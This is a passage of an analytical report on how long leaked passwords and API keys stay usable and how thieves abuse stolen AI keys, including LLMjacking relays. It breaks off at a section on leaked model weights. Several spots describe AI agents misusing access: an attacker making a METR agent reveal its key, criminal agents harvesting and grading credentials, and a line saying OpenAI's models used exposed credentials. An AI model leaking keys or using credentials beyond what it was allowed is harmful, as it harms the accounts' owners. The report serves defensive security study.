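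Both figures are uncertain. The staff must have missed some intruders, and some of those they caught may have got the password by phishing. The difference between exact matches and variations is more reliable, and Google's records are consistent with it. In a week of logins, Thomas and colleagues found only slightly more failed attempts on accounts whose leaked password no longer worked, and no strong evidence that thieves were trying variations. Few thieves seem to have tried them, but changing one character is still poor protection because a program can easily guess the change.

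The abuse came in waves. The table shows the five days on which staff found suspicious activity on the most accounts with guessed passwords.

| Date | Accounts | Leak most closely linked to them | Time since the breach | Time since the leak became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March 2018 | 291 | Compilation of 1.4 billion credentials | – | About 4 months |
| 27 December 2019 | 206 | LinkedIn | 7½ years | 3 to 4 years |
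| 30 September 2019 | 134 | Chegg, a homework site | 17 months | 45 days |
| 28 August 2015 | 125 | Several compilations | – | Not yet public |
| 2 June 2020 | 115 | LiveJournal, a blogging site | 41 months | 7 days |

For Chegg and LiveJournal, the times in the last two columns differ greatly because the waves arrived long after the breaches but within weeks of the public listing on Have I Been Pwned, a site where people can check whether their details have leaked. One explanation is that a small group held the passwords at first, and many more people tried them once the data spread. The original thieves may also have been using them for months, since a few careful logins would not have stood out. Tripwire detected thieves using passwords from breaches that never became public.

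The dates could also mislead, because they show when staff noticed a problem, which may be later than the first login. News of a breach might also have prompted staff to look more closely. Two waves don't fit the pattern. The LinkedIn wave came years after that data was public. All 206 accounts also appeared in the compilation of 1.4 billion credentials, so the intruders may have been working through that list. The August 2015 wave came more than a year before any of the compilations linked to it became public. Those intruders may have used older leaks that the compilations later included.

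The period just after the public listing seems to have been especially dangerous for people who used the same password at Chegg and at the university. Many would not have known to act, since eight of the 19 people the researchers asked about a particular breached site didn't know they had an account there. Seven of those eight accounts were at Chegg. The university made 27 of the people surveyed change their passwords, and nine of them said they had again chosen one they used elsewhere.

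### Passwords that thieves used years later

Some of the longest known delays between the theft of a credential and its use come from investigations of company break-ins. In 2024 a criminal group broke into the accounts of customers of Snowflake, a cloud platform where businesses store and analyse data. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, traced every incident it handled to a stolen customer credential. The attacks began on 14 April, according to SecurityWeek, and most of the passwords came from old infections with information-stealing malware.

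According to Vulners, the earliest of those infections dated from November 2020, so at least one password still worked more than 40 months after malware copied it. Decoy studies are too short to detect such a delay. Even the UCL team, which recorded late bursts of visits to the accounts it had exposed to malware, stopped monitoring them after seven months.

The passwords still worked because their owners had never changed them. The accounts did not require a second proof of identity and accepted logins from any network. Some of the infected computers belonged to contractors who used them for both work and personal activities, according to SecurityWeek. A customer could have had its password stolen from a machine that its security staff had never seen.

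*Snowflake Users Targeted for Data Theft and Extortion* (Pernet, 2024) reports that the group took data from about 165 organisations, while CyberMaterial describes the same number as "potentially exposed". Snowflake has more than 9,820 customers, so 165 would be about 1.7% of them. The group demanded money from its victims and made over $2 million, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Unpacking the 2024 Snowflake Data Breach*.

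The 40-month figure, like the fastest time in a decoy experiment, is an extreme value. The typical delay among the stolen passwords could be much shorter. The figure also measures only the time until this group used the password, and someone else could have logged in earlier without being noticed.

Investigators start with the accounts that intruders entered, so they can't tell what share of stolen passwords thieves use. The malware that stole the passwords used against Snowflake customers in 2024 may have copied thousands of other Snowflake passwords that had stopped working by then or that nobody tried. To calculate the share, researchers would need a list of every password stolen in 2020 and a record of what happened to each.

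At least 79.7% of the accounts used by the group that breached Snowflake customers had earlier credential exposure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Breaches Snowflake Customers, Victims Extorted*. The owners of those accounts might have discovered the exposure before the intrusions by searching known malware leaks.

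## How long exposed keys stay usable

Some of the passwords used against Snowflake customers still worked more than three years after malware had copied them. Keys on public web pages can keep working just as long. To measure this, researchers search public sources for keys, check with the issuing company whether each one still works, and sometimes check again months later. These scans show how long a thief could have used a key, but they don't detect actual use.

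### Keys on web pages

The 1,748 working credentials that Demir and colleagues found on websites came from 14 providers, including AWS, OpenAI and the payment company Stripe. They appeared on 9,804 pages, but far fewer organisations had made a mistake. One key appeared 3,752 times because it was in an outside company's script that many sites loaded.

The team used records from the HTTP Archive, which regularly opens popular websites in a browser and saves what the browser receives. About 84% of the exposures were in JavaScript, the code that runs in a visitor's browser, and 62% of those were in bundles, the files that software creates by packing a site's code together. Someone searching the site's source code could easily miss these keys, because the software may insert them only when it builds the bundle.

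The team tested each key by checking the reply's status code, which shows whether the provider accepted the request, and never read or stored the rest of the reply. They found strings resembling 557 kinds of credential but tested only those from the 14 providers, and they searched only home pages, so the true number of working keys on the web must be higher.

The team calculated the average exposure of 12 months by searching for each working key in nine HTTP Archive snapshots going back up to five years. They counted a match when the same website had contained a string with the same first 15 characters. Exposures ranged from 1 to 60 months, and some may be longer because the search stopped at five years.

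### What the 12-month average means

A scan on a single date is far more likely to find a key that stays usable for two years than one that its owner revokes the next day, so a typical exposed key may last much less than 12 months.

A scan of leaked keys that still work can overstate how long most leaked keys last. Suppose 100 keys leak every month. Owners revoke 90 of them after a day, and the other 10 stay live for 24 months. On any given date, about 3 of the short-lived keys and 240 of the long-lived ones work. A scan would find that these keys had been public for about 12 months on average, even though 90% of leaked keys lasted one day.

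The average exposure time of the keys a scan catches understates how long they will stay exposed, because their exposure hasn't ended yet. In the example, almost all of them will stay exposed for 24 months.

Demir and colleagues also report a drop of roughly 10% in the first month after exposure. They infer that few owners act promptly, but their sample can't support that conclusion. It contained only keys that still worked in autumn 2025, so it excluded any that owners had quickly revoked.

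Exposures lasted longest for Slack and the link shortener Bitly, and were shorter for AWS and Microsoft's cloud service Azure. The difference may be because some providers find and disable leaked keys faster, but the team did not test this.

### Keys that became sensitive later

A key can become dangerous years after its owner deliberately publishes it. Google long told developers that API keys for services such as Google Maps were not secrets and could go in a web page. But when someone enables Google's AI model Gemini in the same cloud project, the project's existing unrestricted keys can start to work for Gemini too. Anyone who copies one of these keys from a web page may then be able to read files that the owner has uploaded to Gemini, or use the model at the owner's expense, and one Gemini bill came to $82,314.

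Leon's *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* reports that Truffle Security found 2,863 live keys with this problem in a public archive of web pages from November 2025. One belonged to Google itself and had been public since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. These keys are in addition to the 1,748 above, because Google was not among the 14 providers that Demir and colleagues tested.

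For such a key, the Gemini exposure window begins when someone enables Gemini, which may be years after the key went online. The scan could not show when Gemini was enabled. Public keys that an owner reviewed in 2023 and correctly judged harmless could have given access to Gemini by 2025, even if the owner published nothing new.

Truffle Security reported the problem on 21 November 2025. Google first replied that the behaviour was intended, then accepted it as a bug after seeing examples from its own websites. By 12 December it had begun to block the exposed keys from accessing Gemini, but in early February 2026 it was still working on the underlying cause.

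### AI keys in iPhone apps

In *Mind your key*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 444 iPhone apps with AI features, collected from the US App Store in October 2025. They recorded what each app sent from a phone under their control, then sent a single short request to check whether a stranger could use the same access. In 282 apps (64%), a stranger could have used an AI model through the developer's account.

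Only 54 of these apps, or 12% of all the apps tested, sent a readable key to the AI provider. Another 136 sent a token for an intermediate server, which passed requests on to the AI model. The remaining 92 used a server that accepted requests from anyone, so there was no credential to steal or revoke.

The team warned the developers and repeated the requests 90 days later.

| Result after 90 days | Apps | Share |
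|---|---|---|
| Access still worked | 66 | 23% |
| Server refused access | 78 | 28% |
| Server unreachable | 83 | 29% |
| Other error, or too many requests | 55 | 20% |

The team confirmed continued access in only 23% of the apps. The 72% given in the paper's abstract as still exploitable includes every app whose server did not refuse access, even those the team could no longer reach.

The 28% overstates how many developers responded to the warning. In 51 of those 78 apps, the server rejected an expired token, but the app might still have given a new user a working one. The other 27 showed a clearer change, with 15 developers having revoked an AI key and 12 having added a check to an open server. Of the 54 apps that had sent readable AI keys, at most five still gave confirmed access.

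### Old leaks on GitHub

In 2018, researchers searched billions of GitHub files for keys and tracked how quickly the keys disappeared. About 6% were gone within an hour, 12% within a day and 19% after 16 days. None of the owners who removed a key but kept the repository erased the key from its history, so anyone could still find it there. The researchers didn't test the keys for ethical reasons, so they couldn't tell how many still worked.

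Of the secrets GitGuardian had confirmed as valid in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and just over 64% in January 2026, according to its 2026 report. The share still valid was 66% for secrets from 2023, 70% for those from 2024 and 77% for those from 2025, according to GitGuardian's summary of the results.

Owners who revoke a leaked key seem to do it early. About 23% of the secrets from 2025 had stopped working after at most about a year. Fewer than a tenth of the 2022 secrets that still worked in January 2025 stopped working over the next year.

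These percentages exclude keys that providers disabled before GitGuardian first checked them, so the share of all leaked keys that stay valid for years must be lower. GitGuardian also estimates that about 10% of valid secrets carry little risk, for example because they only give access to a test system.

### Keys published by a worm

On 24 November 2025, a worm (malware that spreads by itself) called Shai-Hulud 2.0 began spreading through packages on npm, the JavaScript registry. It copied credentials from infected machines and posted them in public GitHub repositories. Because it posted many kinds of credential in the same place, researchers can compare how long each kind stayed usable, which ordinary scans do not allow.

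Only a small fraction of the strings the worm collected were working credentials. *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* (2025), by the cloud security company Wiz, counted up to 400,000 different secrets, of which only about 2.5%, or 10,000, had been verified. More than half of those were tokens that soon expired, leaving fewer than 5,000. GitGuardian searched the data separately and found at least 3,760 secrets that still worked.

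Wiz's *Snipping the Long Tail of Shai-Hulud 2.0* reports that more than 60% of the leaked npm tokens were still valid on 1 December. By 28 December, less than 10% were still valid, but the share was much higher for other leaked credentials.

| Credential | Revoked by 28 December | Still valid |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub tokens | Over 95% | Dozens |
| npm tokens | Over 90% | About a dozen |
| Cloud credentials | About 50% | Hundreds |
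| AI API keys | "Low" | Over 200 |

GitHub and npm were at the centre of the attack and could revoke their own tokens. Revoking most of the cloud and AI keys probably depended on their owners, who first had to learn that a machine had been infected. It is unclear why so many AI keys stayed valid in public GitHub repositories, which GitHub scans for leaked keys. Wiz doesn't say how many AI keys leaked in total, so the share that stayed valid is unknown. The worm also kept infecting machines until late December, so some owners had only had a few days to react.

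The delay may have contributed to a $7 million theft. Trust Wallet, which makes software for storing cryptocurrency, reported on 25 December that thieves had stolen the money through a malicious update to its browser extension. The worm had published credentials that could have let someone release such an update, and Trust Wallet later said it had high confidence that the theft was likely related to the worm. If so, the thieves struck about a month after the leak.

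### Who can revoke a key

To rotate a key without an outage, its owner has to find every place that uses the old one, which can be difficult. On the machines infected by the worm, each working secret appeared in about eight places on average, according to GitGuardian. Rotation also doesn't shut out a thief who has already used the old key to create a new user account, as one visitor to Orca's decoys tried to do.

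Warnings work much better for some credentials than for others. Within two weeks of Demir and colleagues emailing the owners of exposed credentials, owners had revoked 55% of the AWS keys, but only one Telegram credential and one Bitly credential. The team could not reach everyone because 58% of its emails bounced.

Some owners kept a key public on purpose. One company explained that its AWS key could only add records to a single data stream, and that running a server to hide the key would cost too much. Its reasoning may be sound, but several other owners who called their keys safe were mistaken. For example, an exposed GitHub credential could change the firmware for radio transmitters used in drones around the world, but the firmware's developer thought it could only read public code.

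GitHub's reports to key issuers don't depend on the owner reading an email, but they cover only public code on GitHub and keys from companies that take part. GitHub's push protection can also stop a developer from publishing a key that it recognises. New kinds of key may get through before GitHub can detect them, and GitGuardian cites the 113,000 keys it found for the AI company DeepSeek in 2025 as an example of this delay. Neither measure covers a key that first appears when software builds a website's bundle outside GitHub.

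AWS's partial block, often called a quarantine, gives the owner time to replace a leaked key. But AWS must first learn of the leak, and a thief can still use any permission the block doesn't cover.

Google automatically disables service account keys, which programs use to control its cloud, when it finds them in public. It blocks the API keys that Truffle Security reported from accessing Gemini. This protects the owner's AI account without breaking the maps on their website, but only once Google has found the key. Leon points out that, as of early 2026, it was unclear whether Google would warn the owners of older keys.

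Contacting the companies that issue certificates can work when warning the owners does not. GitGuardian and Google compared about a million leaked private keys with public records of the certificates that identify websites. Of the certificates whose keys had leaked, 2,600 were still valid in September 2025. The researchers sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 organisations, but fewer than 10% replied. The certificates were all revoked only after the researchers contacted the issuers.

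A credential that expires stops working without anyone revoking it, provided the server checks the expiry date. Gao and colleagues found one app whose tokens were valid for 100 years and another whose server accepted a one-hour token 128 days after it had expired.

### Tried within minutes, live for a year

Strangers try decoy AWS keys within minutes of their being posted on GitHub, and scans find real keys that still work after a year in public. Trying a key doesn't disable it, so someone could test a key five minutes after it leaks and still be using it when researchers find it a year later.

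The leak channels also differ. Demir and colleagues found most of the keys in the code of ordinary websites, which has no public feed of changes like the one GitHub provides for repositories. Of the few decoy keys that experimenters put on web pages, some were first tried after two or three days and the rest were never tried.

This can't explain why so many old keys on GitHub still work, since the decoys that strangers tried fastest were also on GitHub. Some of the old keys may not interest thieves, who ignored Dyjak's decoy Slack tokens on GitHub. Strangers have probably tried many of the others without the owners noticing. Almost all the recorded uses of Codatus's decoys only checked that a key worked, and such checks would be unlikely to appear on an owner's bill.

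Scans can't show whether anyone else has used an exposed key, because a provider's reply shows only that the key works. Even owners may be unable to tell. The firmware developer reviewed the code's change history after the warning and found no sign of malicious activity, but that review would reveal only changes to the code, not whether someone had copied private files.

Scans also tend to miss the keys that thieves abuse most, because an owner who receives an enormous bill will probably revoke the key before the next scan. The old keys that remain are more likely than other leaked keys to have escaped obvious abuse, so their age is poor evidence that thieves rarely use exposed keys.

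### When revocation comes too late

Entro reported that its decoy AWS keys were first tried after an average of 17 minutes. If outsiders eventually try every leaked key, and the time to the first attempt is exponentially distributed with that mean, the chance that someone has tried a key within *t* minutes is 1 − e^(−*t*/17). The chance that someone tries a key before its owner revokes it is then about 44% if the owner takes 10 minutes and about 97% if the owner takes an hour.

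But many decoys were never tried. If outsiders only ever find a share *f* of the keys, the chance that revocation comes too late is *f* × (1 − e^(−*t*/17)).

| Time until revocation | Every key found | Half found | One in ten found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 6% | 3% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 44% | 22% | 4% |
| 1 hour | 97% | 49% | 10% |
| 1 day | 100% | 50% | 10% |

The middle column is probably the most realistic for an AWS key on GitHub, since outsiders tried roughly half of Codatus's 75 keys. If the owner revokes such a key after an hour, there is about an even chance that someone has already tried it. Reducing that chance to a few per cent would mean revoking the key within about a minute, which in practice requires automation.

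In this model, waiting longer than an hour to revoke a key makes almost no difference, because outsiders find it quickly or not at all. In real leaks, some outsiders take much longer. Suppose that outsiders find half the keys after an average of 17 minutes and another 30% after an average of 30 days, and never find the rest. Revocation would then come too late for about 49% of the keys after an hour and 80% after a year. An owner who has missed the first hour can therefore still prevent a first attempt in about 31% of cases.

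With the slow finders included, about 59% of keys that nobody tries on the first day will be tried later if they stay live. If outsiders instead found half the keys quickly and never found the others, a key untried after a day would almost certainly be safe. Experiments that last a few days can't distinguish between these cases, so an owner who sees no attempts on the first day should still revoke the key.

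## Stolen keys to AI models

A stolen key to an AI model can cost its owner thousands of dollars an hour until someone revokes it. LLMjacking is security researchers' term for running AI models on stolen credentials at the owner's expense (LLM stands for large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots). The credential may be an API key from an AI company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, or a cloud access key, because AWS, Google and Microsoft also let their cloud customers run AI models.

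Most of the evidence on LLMjacking comes from investigations of real thefts, so it shows much more clearly what thieves do with stolen AI keys than how soon they try them or what share of the keys they try.

### From one break-in to a resale business

In May 2024, Sysdig's *LLMjacking* described thieves who took cloud credentials from a web server with a known security flaw and tried to use them to run Anthropic's Claude models on AWS. Their software could check credentials for ten AI services. The checks ran no real prompts and only tested what each credential allowed, so an owner would have seen the theft in a log well before it appeared on a bill.

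Sysdig also found signs of a relay, a server that accepts requests from many users and passes them on to AI models. A relay lets a thief sell access without giving customers the stolen keys. Sysdig had no proof that anyone had sold access in this case, but thought it likely.

Sysdig estimated that such a theft could cost the victim over $46,000 a day. AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes (unrelated to access tokens). AWS let a customer process up to 500,000 tokens a minute with Claude 2, at an average of $0.016 per thousand, which comes to $8 a minute or $11,520 a day. AWS offered the model in four regions with separate limits, so a thief who used the full limit in all four, day and night, would run up $46,080 a day. Nobody had received such a bill in the case Sysdig described.

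Four months later, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) raised its worst-case estimate to over $100,000 a day, because newer models cost more. It also reported that some thieves wanted to use expensive models for free, while others sold access to people whom AI companies had banned or who were in countries under sanctions. One user, apparently at a Russian university, was building a chatbot for a student project.

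Sysdig could read many of the thieves' prompts, and about 95% of them were for role-playing conversations, mostly sexual ones. That percentage may not be typical of thieves in general. Of the more than 85,000 requests Sysdig recorded, 61,000 came within three hours on 11 July 2024 and another 15,000 on 24 July, so a few heavy users could have sent most of them. Some thieves also checked whether an account was recording prompts, and Sysdig could study only those who hadn't checked or didn't care.

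In late July 2024, Microsoft found a more organised operation using its customers' keys to produce illicit content with OpenAI models hosted in Microsoft's cloud, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. The thieves had collected the keys from public websites. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) calls the network Storm-2139 and divides its members into creators, providers and users. Creators wrote the tools, providers adapted them and sold access at different prices, and users generated images, including nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft named four alleged developers, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and a court let it seize a website the group depended on. Suspected members then emailed Microsoft's lawyers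 to blame one another.

One of those emails described a relay with more than 3,500 users, though an accusation from a suspected rival is weak evidence for that number. Relays make it much harder to measure how many people use a stolen key. If thousands of people use one key through the same relay, the AI company's records may show only one internet address.

### What a relay earns and what the victim loses

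By 2026 the resale of stolen access had become a specialized business. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026), which covers a report by Google and its subsidiary Mandiant, describes some groups that break into companies and others that run relays, which investigators call "LLM Mixers". A customer pays the relay and sends it a prompt. The relay uses a stolen key to forward the prompt to an AI company, then passes back the answer. The AI company bills the key's owner.

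One relay charged about $60 a month for unlimited use of advanced models, when a comparable legitimate subscription cost $100 to $250. A thief supplying that relay used one victim's access to make more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, at a cost of nearly $1 million. The relay would need almost 17,000 subscribers to take in that much in a month. A stolen key can therefore cost the victim far more than it earns the thief.

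Revoking stolen keys does hurt these businesses. The same relay announced several outages, probably because victims had discovered the thefts and revoked their keys. But revoking the original key may not be enough. One group that had obtained AI keys tried to create more inside its victims' accounts and quickly ran up over $100,000 in charges, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*. Some thieves also switch on AI services that the victim never ordered, according to Clubic's *Abonnements IA à prix cassés pour les clients*, so a company that doesn't use AI could still be billed for it after leaking a cloud key.

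Sysdig's worst case has since come true. In the thefts that Mandiant investigated in 2026, charges passed $100,000 in a single day, and some companies' totals reached $1 million before they shut the thieves out (Infosecurity Magazine, *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*).

### Three weeks at METR

The fullest public account of a stolen AI key comes from METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In March 2026, one of its researchers was running AI agents, programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks, on a personal server rented from AWS. The researcher had deliberately made the server reachable from the internet, but visitors were supposed to log in through Google. An AI model had written the server's app, and a fault in the app silently switched off the login, so anyone could reach the agents for several days.

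An attacker found the server and told one of the agents to reveal its API key. The attacker also added a login key to the server to get back in later. METR suspects the attacker had been looking through newly registered websites for AI projects built in a hurry.

The stolen key belonged to METR's general account for publicly available models. The attacker used it for three weeks and consumed credits worth about $600,000. The company that made the models had given METR the credits for free, so METR didn't lose that money.

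METR gives three reasons why nobody noticed. Its staff often run very large experiments and were used to strange error messages about usage limits, many of which meant nothing. Its internal dashboard didn't show all users the requests that the AI company had refused for exceeding those limits. And METR wasn't paying, so cost didn't limit the usage, and there was no way to set a limit on this kind of key.

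Staff eventually realised that the rise in usage didn't come from an evaluation and traced it to the server. They shut the server down, replaced every credential on it, revoked all the researcher's access and wiped the researcher's laptop. METR now reviews the security of apps its researchers want to put online, has stricter rules about keeping its credentials on personal machines, and has added spending alerts to keys where it can.

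The theft can last much longer than the exposure because an attacker needs to read the key only once. In this case, outsiders could reach the server for only a few days. METR hasn't published the time of the first request, so the time to first attempt is unknown.

The damage could have been worse with a different key. METR also tests unreleased models and models without their usual safeguards, and it protects the keys to those models with stricter controls. The researcher had no access to those keys, and METR found no sign that the attacker had taken anything except the one key.

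In May, after a tip-off, METR found that attackers were systematically probing its public systems. They tried credential stuffing and phishing, and relied heavily on AI agents to look for weaknesses. METR thinks they wanted money and may have been seeking access to the most advanced models. During the same period, a separate fault had left some sensitive model outputs reachable from the internet. An independent researcher reported the fault, and METR found no evidence that the attackers had discovered it.

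### Which thefts show up on a bill

A month before the METR theft, someone used a stolen Google Cloud key to run up a bill of $82,314 for a three-developer startup in Mexico. The charges came on 11 and 12 February 2026, mostly from Google's Gemini 3 Pro models for images and text, according to Techzine. The company usually spent about $180 a month on Google services. These figures come from a Reddit post by one of the developers, who feared that the bill would bankrupt the company.

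| Case | How long the thief used the access | Value of the use | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2026 | 3 weeks | About $600,000 | About $1,200 |
| Startup in Mexico, February 2026 | 2 days | $82,314 | About $1,700 |
| Company whose access supplied a relay, 2026 | Under 8 hours | Nearly $1 million | About $125,000 |

The thieves who used METR's and the startup's keys spent at fairly similar rates, but the METR theft lasted about ten times as long, most likely because the two organisations were used to different levels of usage. The startup's usual bill was $180 a month, so an extra $1,700 an hour would stand out. METR's own experiments could use that much, and it received no bill.

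Small thefts are the hardest to detect. A thief who used $50 a month would have raised the startup's bill by 28%, but a company that spends thousands would hardly notice the same amount. Testing whether a stolen key works costs almost nothing. One group in the Google report collected keys from public GitHub repositories and tested them with requests too small to set off the victims' alerts.

Charges from even a huge theft may appear too late for the victim to stop it. *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* (2026) is an account by the owners of a family tyre shop in Brazil, who received a bill of about $14,000 after someone used their Google Maps key, one of those that had gained access to Gemini. They report that the charges took 10 hours to appear. By then, a thief spending at the rate in the Mexican case would have spent about $17,000, and the thief who supplied the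 relay would already have finished.

Providers can act sooner because they see the requests as they arrive. In *Unexpected Gemini API charges reported* (2026), another victim says that Google's automated systems flagged suspicious activity on 25 April. Many accounts also have a usage limit, which caps the loss. But Sysdig points out that a thief who uses up the limit can lock the owner out, so the first sign of a theft may be that the owner's product stops working.

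### What the market studies measure

Criminal forums offer some evidence of demand for stolen keys. The security company Bitsight followed thousands of posts on 16 forums from February to August 2026, according to *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026). One seller advertised a hacking tool that runs on stolen OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keys, which the buyer must supply. The keys' owners then pay for attacks on other people's systems. The seller claimed 1,072 findings from scans of 199 machines, but Bitsight could not verify that number.

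Discussion of AI on these forums grew by 45% over the period, but the number of posts is a poor measure of crime. Mentions of ransomware fell by 49%, which Bitsight attributes partly to police takedowns and to criminals moving to private channels. Discussion of stolen AI keys could also rise or fall without any change in the number of thefts.

Prices are also hard to interpret. One reseller on the forums charged $0.053 per million input tokens for GLM, a Chinese model, when the official price was $1.12. The 95% discount could be a sign of stolen keys, but anyone can download GLM and run it on rented computers, so the reseller may not have needed a key.

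Cheap access to other models doesn't necessarily depend on stolen keys, and may be innocent. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 513 open-source projects that turn free AI services, such as chat websites and trial offers, into APIs that other programs can use. The projects drew on 64 services, and 93% of their repositories dated from 2026. Most of the services prohibit at least some of what the projects do. The study shows that someone can sell cheap access without a stolen key, but it doesn't measure how many keys thieves have stolen, because it excluded access that relies only on paid subscriptions or developers' API keys.

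A relay can also save money by giving customers something other than what they ordered. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. They asked each relay factual questions and compared the answers with those from the official service. The answers differed noticeably at 7 of the 10 relays that undercut official prices, and at 2 of the 10 that didn't. A cheaper model, altered instructions or altered settings would each explain the differences. If undercutting official prices made no difference, a gap this large between the two groups would still arise by chance about 7% of the time.

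For identical requests, five of the relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did. Where the team could check, the relays billed customers for the tokens they reported, so a low price per token doesn't guarantee a low bill.

Wu and colleagues did not investigate where the relays got their access. They also left out any relay that accepted only cryptocurrency, which probably excluded many of the criminal ones. Neither their study nor the one by Hou and colleagues shows how much of the resale market depends on stolen keys.

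Google's investigators believe that the $60 relay in their report could make a profit only with stolen keys, because its price was so low. The price alone doesn't prove this, since free trials or substituted models could also keep costs down. The nearly $1 million in charges that the investigators connected with the relay is much better evidence.

### Servers that need no key

Some counts of LLMjacking mostly measure the use of unprotected servers rather than stolen keys. Many people run AI models on their own servers and leave them open to the internet without a password. A stranger who uses one steals computing power, but there is no credential to leak or revoke, and the owner can stop the theft by requiring a login.

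The best-known example is "Bizarre Bazaar", a campaign in which researchers recorded about 35,000 attack sessions. These were mostly attempts on exposed servers, so the figure doesn't measure how often thieves use leaked keys. The sessions also came from more than one operation. Techzine reports that by the end of January 2026, 60% of the traffic came from a party looking for servers that connect AI models to companies' internal systems. That party had no connection to the marketplace that was reselling AI access.

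An open server can still lead to a stolen key, as it did at METR. Between May and July 2026, researchers ran a decoy server with no password that appeared to give AI agents access to tools and data. According to OffSeq's *AI-Native security platform*, about 1,000 sources reached the server but only 24 exploited it, so counting visitors would have overstated exploitation by a factor of about 40. Of those 24, 19 were looking for credentials. Someone later used three of the stolen credentials on a live AWS account, in two cases to run AI models.

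Amazon runs a large network of decoy servers, some of which imitate AI software. In 2026, half of its new AI decoys received their first attempt to exploit a known flaw within 107 minutes, down from 19.5 hours in 2024, and the fastest attempt came after 87 seconds, according to Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026).

The fall in the median is important, but the fastest time, 87 seconds, adds almost no further information. If attempts arrive at a constant rate, the fastest attempt among 100 decoys with that median would come after about 93 seconds on average. Both of Amazon's times also measure attacks on a server, so they don't include the time a thief who gets in still needs to find a key and try it.

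### A restricted model and a guessed address

Some people want access to a model that they can't buy. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and limited it to selected organisations. A handful of people in a private online group gained access on the day of the announcement, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026).

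One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had credentials, but the group still needed the model's web address. Fortune (2026) reports that the group guessed the address from Anthropic's earlier practices, which it knew about from data that hackers had stolen from Mercor, a startup that supplies AI training data. The group used the model regularly, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published the story on 21 April. Tech Brew (2026), also citing Bloomberg, says members were "building simple websites".

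Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

The contractor's credentials had not leaked in public, so the scanners that find keys on GitHub within minutes would not have found them for an attacker or alerted Anthropic. Access came quickly because an insider was ready on the first day. A company that shares a model with dozens of organisations has to rely on all of their staff and contractors, and a web address that follows a predictable pattern adds very little protection.

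The group used Mythos on servers it did not control. It never obtained the model weights, so it couldn't run the model on its own computers. Anthropic could therefore end the group's access by revoking the credentials or blocking the requests.

### AI agents that look for keys

Thieves now use AI agents to find more AI keys. Amazon ran decoys that imitated popular services for accessing AI models. From 3 October to 5 November 2026, the decoys received requests from agents that criminals were running with an open-source hacking tool, Moses writes on Amazon's security blog. Each request an agent sends to a model includes notes about its earlier work, so Amazon received records of the agents' campaigns.

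The largest campaign used stolen keys to pay for the AI it needed to find more keys. According to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, the agents took keys from exposed AI applications, checked that they worked and added them to a shared pool for this purpose. The operators had told the agents to prefer companies' live websites to personal projects, and to grade each credential by whether it worked and what it gave access to.

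The records list hundreds of targets, but not all of them were necessarily compromised. Amazon could not confirm every result in the agents' notes, according to Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms*, and AI agents can be wrong about what they have achieved. The records also cover only agents that happened to contact a decoy.

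The same article reports that the agents also searched GitHub repositories, software packages and container images. Ordinary programs have done this for years and already try AWS keys within minutes, so agents may not make much difference to keys in a well-known format on GitHub. They could make a larger difference elsewhere, because an agent can read an unfamiliar page or program and work out where a credential might be, while a conventional scanner looks for text that matches a pattern. Places where decoy keys went untouched in 2023 or 2024 may be less safe now.

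Amazon recorded an agent that connected to a decoy server, read its list of tools and picked the one that supplied cloud credentials, even though the tools had no public documentation. The agent tried the credentials within ten seconds. Over the next 12.7 minutes it took 94 actions, including mapping the fake company's storage and requesting a key to AI models, according to Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026). Amazon has only moderate confidence that the agent was acting on its own. The ten-second figure doesn't include the time before a visitor connected to the decoy.

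AI agents run by people who aren't criminals may also use an exposed key. OpenAI has disclosed that its models used publicly exposed credentials.

### Thefts that nobody reports

Incident reports cover only thefts that someone notices and decides to disclose. METR did not notice a $600,000 theft for three weeks, even though it employs people who work with AI models every day. Other organisations have probably lost smaller amounts without finding out, and some that did find out will have paid without disclosing the theft.

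The reported losses are therefore likely to be much larger than the typical loss. Suppose that thieves abuse 1,000 keys, taking $100 from each of 900 owners and $50,000 from each of the other 100. If half of the owners with large losses report them publicly and no one else does, the public will hear of 50 thefts with an average loss of $50,000. The average across all 1,000 owners is about $5,100, and the typical owner lost $100.

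Incident reports don't show what share of leaked AI keys are exploited either. Mandiant's "several" cases in 2026 came from companies that hired Mandiant, and forum posts about Gemini bills come from people who received shocking ones. Neither source shows how many AI keys leaked during the same period without being exploited. Scans count exposed keys but don't detect whether anyone used them.

AI companies could combine the two kinds of evidence, because they can see every request made with every key. They would need to count how many of the keys found in public during some period, including those whose owners never complained, received requests from strangers before anyone revoked them. Google did something similar for leaked passwords in 2017.

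## Leaked model weights, and which findings apply to them

An AI company can see every request made with a stolen API key, and it can revoke the key. If someone copies its model's weights, the company can't see requests to the copy or revoke access to it, because the copy runs on computers the company doesn't control.

### Leaks of real models

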